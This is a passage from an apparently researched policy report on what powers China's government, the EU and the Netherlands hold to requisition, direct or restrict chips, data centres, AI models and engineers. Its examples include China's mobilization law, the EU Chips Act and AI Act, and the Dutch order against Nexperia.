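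| 17 | Agency staff may have priority use of vehicles, communications equipment and premises, or requisition them, but must return them and pay for use and damage | To work from a data centre or take over its network equipment for a time |

An intelligence officer who wanted something specific would probably rely on article 14. Its verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "ask" or "demand", and Du and Yu (2020), who summarize Chinese laws in English, translate the phrase as "may require". Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in a serious case. The law doesn't specify whether simply declining a request counts as obstruction.

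None of these articles mentions AI, so the right-hand column is inference. Article 17 fits a data centre fairly well because it covers premises, but processors used for training probably aren't "communications equipment". Weights are neither equipment nor premises, so officials would have to ask for them under article 14. That article applies to citizens, so it also covers engineers. But it requires only "necessary" help with intelligence work, and months of adapting a model for the army may not qualify.

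### The dispute over article 7

Western governments often cite article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as proof that a Chinese company must hand over whatever the state wants. Tanner (2017) supports a version of this view in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, calling the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". Article 7 says the help must be for intelligence work and in accordance with the law, but doesn't otherwise limit its kind, amount or purpose.

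Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, thinks this is too broad a reading of a general clause. Article 7 is in the law's opening chapter of principles, and its phrase "in accordance with the law" suggests that the actual duties come from more specific provisions. Huawei's lawyers similarly told US regulators in 2018 that Chinese law did not oblige the company to build backdoors into its equipment.

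Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers in 2019 that the wording of the statute hardly matters, because the Party and the government can make a company cooperate whether or not a law requires it. Cohen writes in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that the secret police are free to ignore any Chinese law when they think it desirable. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the statute as largely codifying what the intelligence agencies already did.

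Daum seems to be right about the text, and Clarke about the practical risk. For a manager in Hangzhou facing a state security officer, it makes little difference whether the pressure comes from article 7 or from the political system. The source matters more to foreign customers, because a narrower reading or an amendment of article 7 could reduce a risk that came from the article but would not help much with one that comes from the political system.

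Public evidence can't show how often agencies make such requests, because article 7 also requires companies to keep them secret. Nationellt kunskapscentrum om Kina's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a Swedish study of the law, says that Chinese secrecy rules now also cover "work secrets", a vaguer category below state secrets. A company might therefore be unsure whether it could legally tell a customer about a request.

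### Who can declare a mobilization?

China adopted its National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010 and revised it in August 2026, with effect from October 1. The law defines mobilization as turning the country's economic and social strength into defence strength, according to the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), from the Communist Party website 党建网. The trigger is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, notes that "development interests" is new. The term is vague enough that officials might apply it to a foreign embargo on chips.

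The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission propose mobilizing all or part of the country. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to do so, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. The measures end by the same procedure once the threat has passed, but the law sets no deadline. China does not appear to have declared a mobilization under this law since 2010.

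Even in peacetime, the government surveys the resources it could mobilize, and the revised law requires those surveyed to provide true, complete and timely information. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview in the military press with two Chinese national security academics, describes this as a new legal obligation. After a mobilization begins, local mobilization offices can also collect information directly if they can't get it through the usual channels. Officials could use the survey to find out which companies have the most AI processors, much as the US government could use section 705 of the DPA, although the article doesn't mention processors.

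The lawmakers also strengthened the provisions on technology while considering the bill. The National People's Congress' draft revision of April 2026, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), only required the state to set up a data service system for mobilization. The final article 7 adds that the state will lawfully collect and use data closely related to mobilization and keep it secure. Article 8, which was not among the draft's general provisions, commits the state to applying advanced technologies in mobilization and developing capabilities "in emerging fields", as China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) translates it.

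Article 7 directs the state to collect data "lawfully", which suggests that another provision must supply the authority. Article 8 likewise describes what the state will do, without naming AI or ordering any developer to do anything. Some commentators read more into these articles than they contain. Datenna, which sells information about Chinese companies to worried clients, claims in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) that article 7 lets the state collect any closely related data from any Chinese entity and removes any legal barrier between civilian companies and the military.

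### What could a mobilization take?

Once a mobilization begins, the priority rules give officials their clearest claim on a model. Under article 49, companies that supply energy, equipment, materials, technology, data or software for military research and production must meet those needs first. The rule resembles a rated order under the DPA, except that it expressly names data and software. If an arms manufacturer needed a language model to help design drones, the government could tell a developer to serve the manufacturer before commercial customers.

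Article 49 does not specify whether the developer would have to hand over the weights or could provide access from its own servers. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* argues that the law treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets that can be mobilized. That is a reasonable inference from the law's references to software and data, which were already in the draft she analysed. It doesn't show that the army has asked for Kimi K3 or that Moonshot has a mobilization task.

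Under article 63, governments from the county level up may requisition civilian resources (use them temporarily) or expropriate them (generally, take ownership) if official reserves can't meet needs in time. The National People's Congress' *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) provided only for requisition. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) therefore concludes that the revision probably broadens the government's power. The 2010 law defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials used for production, services or daily life. That definition easily covers data centres and their processors, whether private or state-owned, but it covers model weights less clearly, a problem that also arises under the DPA.

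The exemptions protect households more than companies. *China își pune economia pe picior de război*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that the revised law exempts homes and personal belongings. Datenna also lists the assets of care institutions. Neither mentions an exemption for technology companies or foreign investors. In September, a reporter asked Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office whether officials could expropriate the assets and technology of Taiwanese companies in China. According to 联合早报's *大陆修订国防动员法引台商资产疑问 国台办：会保障合法权益*, a spokeswoman said that the law set conditions and procedures and that law-abiding companies had no need to worry, but she did not say that their assets were exempt.

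The state must pay for property it takes, but perhaps not for all of the owner's losses. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses from expropriation or requisition. Suppose the army used a cloud company's data centre for three months, wore out 50 million yuan worth of equipment, and drove away customers who would have paid 200 million yuan over the following year. The company would have a good claim for the equipment but a much weaker one for the lost income, because Chinese law usually distinguishes direct losses from expected income.

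In a mobilization, the government can also require engineers to serve, which rated orders under the DPA don't allow. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe defence service, with exceptions for pregnancy, illness and some teachers. Article 60 also assigns defence support tasks and peacetime training to organizations in certain industries. Datenna's list of these industries includes telecommunications and cybersecurity but not AI, so a cloud company owned by a telecom operator is more clearly covered than an independent model developer. Some engineers belong to the militia, a part-time force under military direction. *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes militia units drawn from private companies' AI and IT staff. Once a mobilization begins, reservists whom the state plans to call up need permission to leave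 the place where they are registered.

Article 73 also lets the state control telecommunications and information networks, so it can decide which AI services stay online. Adevărul reports that companies that refuse their mobilization duties can be fined and forced to carry them out, and that individuals who refuse can be detained or prosecuted. The law requires such special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely, but a company would have trouble enforcing that limit because Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Party, as Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out.

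### Civil emergencies and data

Local officials can requisition some computing power without a national mobilization. China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. It lets governments from the county level up requisition equipment, facilities, premises and vehicles, but it does not list software or data. Governments must return the property afterwards and pay fair compensation if they damage it. During a flood, a city could use this power to run forecasts on a local company's servers, but it could hardly justify keeping a copy of the company's model. Citizens also have a general duty to take part in emergency work, which might extend to the engineers who run those servers.

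The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to the police and state security agencies, according to China Justice Observer. A company that runs a chatbot is a network operator, so its engineers would have to help if the agencies asked it to identify a user or explain how its model produced an answer. With the State Council's approval, the law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a serious threat to public order. Lawmakers amended the law in October 2025, and Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* explains that a new article covers support for AI innovation, infrastructure and risk prevention. The new article sets policy goals and does not give the government power to take models.

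The 2021 Data Security Law probably fits model weights better than the other laws do. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would include a model's files. Police and state security agencies can collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, subject to strict approval procedures, and companies must cooperate. If model files count as data, investigators could obtain a copy of a model. The law doesn't clearly allow them to give that copy to the army to run as a service. Because processors are not data, the army would also need to find its own computing power.

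These laws also apply to foreign companies in China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, or NCSC (2023), warns that the laws may compel American companies' Chinese employees to help with intelligence work. This is a rival government's interpretation of the laws.

### Control without an emergency

The Chinese Communist Party has organizations inside many companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three Party members, and company law requires businesses to provide what these organizations need to operate. In a state-owned company, the Party committee has a leading role in major decisions. In a private company, it is formally supposed to promote Party policy and make sure the company obeys the law. It has no general legal right to order a private company to release or withdraw a model. A committee that includes senior managers may still have considerable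 influence, but outsiders rarely see it.

Special management shares give the state a more formal role. These are small stakes, often of 1 percent, that carry far more rights than a stake of that size normally would. In 2021 a company backed by state funds acquired 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary that held licences for some of ByteDance's main Chinese services. It also got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That director can't outvote the other two, but few boards would overrule the state's representative lightly. ByteDance has said the stake does not affect its business outside China. The arrangement is similar to the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, except that its main purpose seems to be influence over online content.

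Regulators can also stop a model from reaching the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Applicants describe their training data and test the model's answers. The technical standard asks for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. Officials can use registration to delay a launch or demand changes to the model. This gives them more legal control over a model's behaviour than the US government has, but they don't normally get a copy of the weights through this process.

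The state has the most direct control over the companies it owns. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom all run data centres and sell cloud services, and the Party chooses their top executives. If the government wants computing power for a public project, it can tell these companies to provide it and replace managers who object, so it doesn't need to requisition anything. But private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent own a large share of the country's computing power, and the state has to direct them by other means.

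### Guidance on which chips to buy

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to comply with US export rules. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands and had started testing them with suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after receiving the instruction. The regulator did not publish an order, so the account depends on people who spoke to the newspaper. Nobody has identified a law that required the companies to obey.

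Nvidia's accounts are consistent with the companies having complied with this guidance and with earlier guidance against the H20, another Nvidia chip for China. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. Beijing's guidance wasn't the only cause, since the United States had blocked H20 sales in April and resumed licensing them only in the summer. Nvidia's finance chief said large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

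The government went further with data centres it helped fund. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The government could enforce this by withholding money. In January 2026, however, Reuters reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent approval to buy hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips. The government was apparently deciding case by case how much dependence on Nvidia to accept.

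The government had more trouble getting Chinese chips to do the same work. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend processors after its R1 model succeeded in January 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials could influence which chips DeepSeek tried, and the company apparently cooperated, but the chips weren't good enough to train the model.

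### Limits on travel

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, but had not formally banned it. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. People who went anyway were to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, say whom they had met.

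The Information reported the following month that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, was holding their passports. If that is accurate, at least one company was helping to enforce travel restrictions on its staff. The report doesn't show that the government ordered High-Flyer to keep the passports, and a company with valuable trade secrets might do so for its own reasons. The report is even weaker evidence that the state could direct the engineers' daily work.

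### Where Beijing's reach ends

China's government has legal authority over the chip factories on its territory, but those factories depend on foreign equipment. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and a Chinese requisition order has no force in the Netherlands. Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports that other countries depend on, as it did after the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia. Retaliation might persuade a foreign government to allow a sale, but China's factories would not have the machines until then.

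Data centres abroad present a similar problem. Chinese companies have rented foreign computing power to train models, partly because they can't buy enough advanced chips at home. Beijing could order a parent company in China to cancel a foreign contract, recall its engineers or move a model's weights back to Chinese servers. But it couldn't requisition a data centre in Malaysia, and the Malaysian owner could refuse to cooperate. Washington may have more say than Beijing over how much foreign computing power a Chinese developer can use, because of the November 2026 US licence requirement for chips sent to such data centres.

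Beijing also can't recall published weights. The government could order Moonshot to stop publishing new models and remove Kimi K3 from its own website, but it couldn't make a company in São Paulo delete its downloaded copy.

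## What emergency powers does the European Union hold over chips and digital infrastructure?

The European Union has much narrower powers than China's government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has powers under several separate laws, most of which deal with shortages, security failures or unsafe products. It has no general authority to occupy a data centre or make an AI developer work for an army, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The law on chips comes closest to the US system of rated orders.

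### How a chip shortage becomes a crisis

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Chips Act, followed the chip shortages of the pandemic years. In normal times, the Commission maps the EU's chip industry and watches for warning signs such as unusually long delivery times, price surges and foreign export restrictions (Articles 19 and 20). Member states identify the companies on their territory whose failure would do the most damage (Article 21). Companies can decline to give information during this routine monitoring.

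A national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must alert the Commission. Under Article 22, the Commission must then call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, on which every member state has a representative, and consult relevant countries outside the EU. Governments can discuss buying chips together as a precaution, but no company has to change its production.

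A crisis under Article 23 must meet two conditions. First, serious disruptions in the supply chain or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU must have caused significant shortages. Second, the shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to the point of seriously harming those sectors, so high prices or long waits for new laptops would not be enough. The critical sectors include energy, transport, banking, health, digital infrastructure and defence.

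The Commission can propose activating the crisis stage if it has concrete and reliable evidence of a crisis, but the decision belongs to the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Activation takes a qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission's original 2022 proposal for the law would have let it activate the crisis stage alone.

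The crisis stage can last up to 12 months. The Council can extend it more than once, on a proposal from the Commission, if the conditions still hold. When it ends, all measures under the three crisis tools end immediately.

The Council does not appear to have ever activated the Chips Act's crisis stage. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace the Act, summarizes an evaluation of how the Act worked up to November 2025. It describes a 2025 simulation exercise with member states and cites the Nexperia case as a supply shock, but mentions no activation. It is therefore unclear how quickly 27 governments would agree that a shortage was serious enough to activate the crisis stage.

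### The three crisis tools

Once the Council has activated the crisis stage, the Commission can use three tools.

| Tool | What the Commission can do | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 25) | Require chip companies to report their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions | €300,000, or €50,000 for a small or medium-sized company |
| Priority-rated orders (Article 26) | Require certain companies to accept an order and fill it first | 1.5 percent of daily turnover for each working day of non-compliance, or 0.5 percent for a small or medium-sized company |
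| Common purchasing (Article 27) | Buy chips for member states that want to take part | None, because a seller can decline |

The penalties, set out in Article 33, apply only to companies that break the rules intentionally or through gross negligence.

Information requests cover the most companies, because the Commission can send them to any business in the EU's chip supply chain. It might ask a manufacturer how much stock it has and what it expects each of its EU factories to produce over the next three months. The Commission can't demand information whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security. A company must also tell the Commission if a foreign government asks about its chip business, and can be fined up to €150,000 if it doesn't.

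The Commission can act as a common purchaser if at least two member states ask it to buy on their behalf. It can negotiate for all the countries that join, so that they don't bid against each other. It can also help finance production in return for a first claim on the output, but it can't take chips that a manufacturer has promised to someone else.

### Who has to fill a priority order?

EU priority orders mainly cover factories whose owners applied for one of two special statuses, whereas a rated order under the US Defense Production Act can go to almost any American company that sells what the government needs. An integrated production facility makes chips or chipmaking equipment and may also design chips, while an open EU foundry makes chips for unrelated companies. Both must be the first of their kind in the EU. In return for accepting priority orders, they get faster permits and a stronger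 case for public subsidies. If the Commission withdraws a factory's status, the factory must still accept priority orders for the rest of the original term.

Subsidies help explain why companies agree. When the Commission approved German aid for Infineon's new factory, it noted that the company would apply for the status and accept its obligations, according to Techzine's *EU approves German €920M subsidy for Infineon factory*.

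The Commission can also send priority orders to other chip companies that agreed to this possibility when they received public support and, lastly, to companies in the EU that receive a priority order from a foreign government. Suppose the US government told an American chipmaker to reserve the output of its German factory for the US military. If this significantly affected a critical sector in Europe, the Commission could issue a competing order, even if the factory had never applied for the special status.

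The customer must be in a critical sector, or supply one, and must have tried to protect itself against shortages. A hospital supplier that kept no stock and relied on one factory might not qualify. The Commission can ask for evidence. It may use priority orders only as a last resort.

Article 26 requires a "fair and reasonable price". The Act's introductory recitals suggest using average market prices over recent years and giving reasons for any increase. If a chip sold for €2, €2 and €2.60 in the past three years but now costs €6, the average would be €2.20. A factory paid that average would give up much of the profit it could have made from the shortage.

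Before issuing an order, the Commission must let the company comment on whether the order is feasible. It can't issue the order if the company lacks the capability, capacity or technical means to fill it, even with priority. It also can't do so if the order would place an unreasonable economic burden on the company and cause it particular hardship, for instance by putting the business at substantial risk. Under the recitals, the Commission also shouldn't order products that the factory doesn't supply. A company that complies isn't liable to other customers for contracts it had to break as a result.

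The penalties are modest for a large manufacturer. A company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion takes in €10 million a day, so it could owe up to €150,000 for each working day it refused. Over 250 working days, that would be €37.5 million, or about 1 percent of its annual turnover. Some companies might pay that to keep an important customer, although they would also risk future subsidies. Unlike the US law, the Chips Act has no prison penalty for executives.

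### A hospital shortage and an AI chip shortage

Priority orders are best suited to fairly ordinary chips. The Act's recitals give medical and diagnostic equipment as their example of an essential product. Suppose a maker of hospital scanners can't get a sensor chip, and hospitals in several countries can't repair their machines. A national authority alerts the Commission, the Board meets, and the Council activates the crisis stage. The scanner company shows that it has used up its stock and looked for other suppliers.

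The Commission then has to find a factory. Design & Reuse, a chip industry website, reports that ams-OSRAM's recognized project in Austria will make 180-nanometre chips. This technology is old but still common in sensors. If the scanner company needs 200,000 chips of 25 square millimetres each, the order would take around 200 silicon wafers, since a wafer 200 millimetres across might yield about 1,000 working chips. That is a small job for a large factory, and moving it to the front of the queue could solve the problem within months if the production line was already running.

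If a cloud company that serves hospitals and government ministries couldn't replace 10,000 failing AI accelerators, the shortage might count as a crisis, because cloud services are part of digital infrastructure. A developer that only wanted more accelerators to train a bigger model would have a much weaker case.

Even if the Council agreed there was a crisis, the Commission would have no suitable factory to send the order to. The European Commission acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators in Taiwan, where an EU order would have no legal force.

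In October 2025, the European Commission gave the special status to four projects: ams-OSRAM's, STMicroelectronics' in Italy, and Infineon's and ESMC's in Dresden. ESMC is a joint venture between TSMC and three European companies. Its factory will make 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre chips for cars and industry, and won't reach full capacity until 2029, according to the Commission's announcement of the subsidy. It would be technically unable to fill an order for the latest AI accelerators.

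The Commission has since recognized a fifth project, Silicon Box's plant in Italy, which will package chips for uses that include AI and data centres. The plant isn't due to reach full capacity until 2033, and it would still need advanced chips from elsewhere.

Priority orders could still help secure some parts of an AI server, such as Infineon's power chips. A shortage of those could delay a data centre even if its accelerators had arrived. But the EU's main chokepoint is ASML, whose machines TSMC needs to make advanced chips, and ASML isn't among the five recognized projects. A chip factory can also take years to build and equip, so getting a machine sooner would do little for a hospital that needed accelerators this month.

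### A general law for market emergencies

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2747 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), called the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, or IMERA, covers a wider range of crises. The EU adopted it after the pandemic, during which some member states closed borders and blocked mask exports to their neighbours. It has applied since May 29, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*.

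The law has three levels:

- In contingency mode, the default, the Commission and member states run exercises and watch for early warnings.
- In vigilance mode, which the Council can activate if a crisis emerges, they monitor supplies of critical goods and services more closely.
- In emergency mode, which the Council can activate if the disruption is severe, the Commission can also request information from companies and ask them to give certain orders priority.

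Under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA), vigilance mode and emergency mode each last up to six months, and the Council can extend them. IMERA's priority requests are much weaker than orders under the Chips Act, because a company can decline a request if it explains why. A company that accepts a request must fulfil it.

IMERA's supply measures exclude semiconductors, medicines, medical devices, energy products and financial services, most of which have their own EU crisis rules. The Commission therefore can't use IMERA to get around the limits on priority orders in the Chips Act. A complete server is not itself a semiconductor, so officials might argue that IMERA covers servers even though it excludes the accelerators inside them. A court might see that argument as a way around the exclusion.

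Digital services are not on the list of exclusions. EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*, an official summary, says the law is meant to keep critical services available as well as goods. If a cyberattack shut down a large cloud provider that many hospitals used, and the EU activated emergency mode, the Commission could probably ask other providers how much spare capacity they had. It is less certain that it could formally ask them to serve the hospitals first, because lawmakers wrote the rules on priority requests mainly with goods in mind. It could not take over the providers' servers.

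There is no public sign that the Council has used vigilance or emergency mode since IMERA began to apply.

### Networks and cloud services

The EU's main cybersecurity law, Directive 2022/2555 or NIS2, covers telecom networks, cloud companies and data centres. National authorities enforce it and can inspect a company, give it binding instructions and order it to fix security problems by a deadline. If a large cloud provider still refuses, they can seek to suspend any authorization it holds to provide a service and to temporarily bar its chief executive from managing the company. Maximum fines for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

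A government can't necessarily use these powers against every cloud company that operates on its territory, because the main authority over a cloud or data centre company is usually the country where it has its EU headquarters. Several of the largest American providers have theirs in Ireland or Luxembourg, so a Polish regulator worried about one of them might have to ask the Irish or Luxembourg regulator to act. Neither regulator could use the directive to demand computing power for the state.

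Financial regulators can put pressure on cloud companies through their customers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets EU supervisors designate the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on most. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company withholds information, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months.

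If a provider doesn't deal with a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts. For example, if a bank ran its fraud-detection model on a cloud service with a dangerous security flaw, the regulator couldn't make the cloud company shut down the service, but it could make the bank stop using it. But if hundreds of banks depended on the same service, ordering them all to stop could cause the financial disruption the law is meant to prevent. Supervisors have used their power to designate companies, but they don't appear to have ordered banks to leave any of them.

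### Restricting an AI model

The EU's strongest power over AI deployment comes from the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

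The Commission can begin by demanding documents from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, either to check compliance when the documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. This might let officials study a model closely, but only to evaluate it. The Act doesn't give the Commission a right to run the model for public services or hand it to an army.

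Before restricting a model, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. The developer normally has at least 10 working days to comment on a proposed measure, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, and the Commission wouldn't have to argue that using a model over the internet is an export.

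The power is still limited. The Commission can cut off access to a model in the EU, but the developer could continue to serve customers elsewhere. The Commission couldn't recall published weights that Europeans had already downloaded. A developer with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore a fine. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act, so the Commission may find it harder to act against those models before then.

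The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict a model so far. The power took effect only a few months ago, so this does not show how willing officials would be to use it. A developer that earns a lot in Europe has good reason to negotiate before the Commission makes a formal request.

### Chips Act 2.0

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Chips Act. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree on the text, and there is no sign that they have. The Commission found that the current law had helped attract more than €52 billion in public and private investment commitments, but that the EU still knew too little about its supply chains to prepare well for a crisis.

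The proposal would keep the two-part definition of a crisis, the Council's vote and the existing maximum penalties. Its biggest change to the crisis rules would let the Commission demand information before a crisis begins. It could send these requests to any company in the chip supply chain that sells products or services in the EU, including Nvidia. The Commission could ask about expected deliveries to Europe, but the maximum fine of €300,000 would mean little to a company of Nvidia's size.

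Companies could avoid individual requests at this stage by joining a new platform where chipmakers and their customers would share supply data. The platform would combine the data so that nobody could identify a particular company's answers. Only companies that count as "domestic" could join, so a foreign supplier might not have this option.

The proposal would also replace the current special status with a new one that covers more of the supply chain, and would extend priority orders to "strategic projects". If a sector ignored recommendations to protect itself against shortages, the Commission could require its companies to hold stocks of chips or find a second supplier. For some critical sectors this might help more than priority orders, because stocks are available as soon as a shortage begins.

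None of this would give the EU a supply of AI accelerators soon. The Commission wants an advanced chip factory in the EU to be the top strategic project, but says pilot production might not begin until sometime between 2030 and 2033. Large-scale production would take longer.

In January, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first assessment, partly because the Commission hadn't explained how much technological independence the EU wanted for different types of chips. The board accepted a revised version in March but still found too little in it about the risk of wasting money. That risk matters for AI chips because the EU could spend billions on a factory that cloud companies didn't want to use. Businesses the Commission consulted said that building and running chip factories costs more in Europe than in East Asia, and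 that demand for European AI chips was weak.

During the debate over the first Act, German industry also argued that multinational companies needed to know, before deciding to invest in the EU, when it might use its crisis powers to intervene in their business. The new proposal does little to address this concern, because it leaves the conditions for a crisis unchanged. Sharing supply data is also sensitive, because competitors could learn a lot from information about a company's stocks and customers.

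All 27 member states signed a declaration in September 2025 calling for a stronger Chips Act, but they still have to agree on how to pay for it. Much of the money would have to come from the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which they are still negotiating.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission presents Chips Act 2.0 as part of a package that includes the Cloud and AI Development Act. That act, which is not yet law, is meant to encourage building data centres across the EU, partly to create demand for European AI chips. The Commission's 2025 plan for AI set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

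Its most contentious question is likely to be whether public bodies should favour European cloud companies. A similar dispute delayed an EU security certificate for cloud services for years. France wanted the highest level of the certificate to exclude companies that foreign governments could order to hand over data. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected that this would shut out American providers and leave customers with fewer, more expensive choices. American cloud companies also opposed the exclusion.

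After the June order against Anthropic, supporters of European cloud companies can point out that Washington can cut off a service as well as demand data from it. But a European data centre running an American model on Nvidia chips would still depend on the United States for both. More of the machines would, however, be on EU territory, where member states' emergency laws might apply to them.

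## What can European governments and Taiwan seize or direct on their own?

European governments also have their own emergency laws, and the Netherlands used one against the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes cheap, simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI processors. But like makers of AI hardware, it depends on plants in several countries, and the Dutch government had authority over only some of them.

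### The Goods Availability Act

The original text of the Dutch law, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), let a minister act to keep goods available in case of war, the danger of war or related circumstances. The current version lets a minister act "in preparation for emergencies", according to a parliamentary question in Tweede Kamer (2025), which asked what emergency the government was relying on. That wording would let a minister act before an emergency starts.

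Under the 1952 text, a minister could order whoever held the goods to:

- leave them, their location and their use unchanged unless the minister gave written permission;
- make changes that the minister specified, or let officials make them;
- stop using them up or processing them without permission; or
- maintain them properly.

"Goods" meant any property, movable or fixed, tangible or intangible, which would include a data centre and perhaps a model's weights. The state had to compensate holders for their losses, and special commissions set the amount if the two sides couldn't agree. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed an order could face up to two years in prison. Besides stopping activity, the minister could use the company's own equipment to enforce an order and require its staff to help.

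Economics minister Vincent Karremans used only his power to block company decisions. His order of September 30, 2025 barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the order more mildly, as letting the minister block or reverse harmful decisions while normal production continued. The two descriptions are compatible because a ban on making changes without permission lets the minister veto them.

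### The order, the court and China's response

Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He said Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. In a second *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated November 19, he added that there had been plans to close or sharply reduce Nexperia's European sites once the transfer had gone far enough.

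The timing led to suspicion that Washington was behind the order. Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025) notes that the order came a day after the United States extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which affected Nexperia because Wingtech was on the blacklist. Karremans said he had acted without instructions from any country. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. This gave the Dutch government another reason to want Zhang gone, but it doesn't prove that the Americans asked for the order.

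On October 1 several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, to investigate how the company was being run. The court, not the minister, suspended Zhang. It also appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech lost more through this ruling than through the minister's veto, because it could no longer outvote anyone at shareholder meetings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that the minister's order played no role in the court's later decision to keep these measures, and that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary. The two cases still overlapped, because the state joined the court case as an interested party and one of the court's concerns was that Nexperia had broken commitments to the government.

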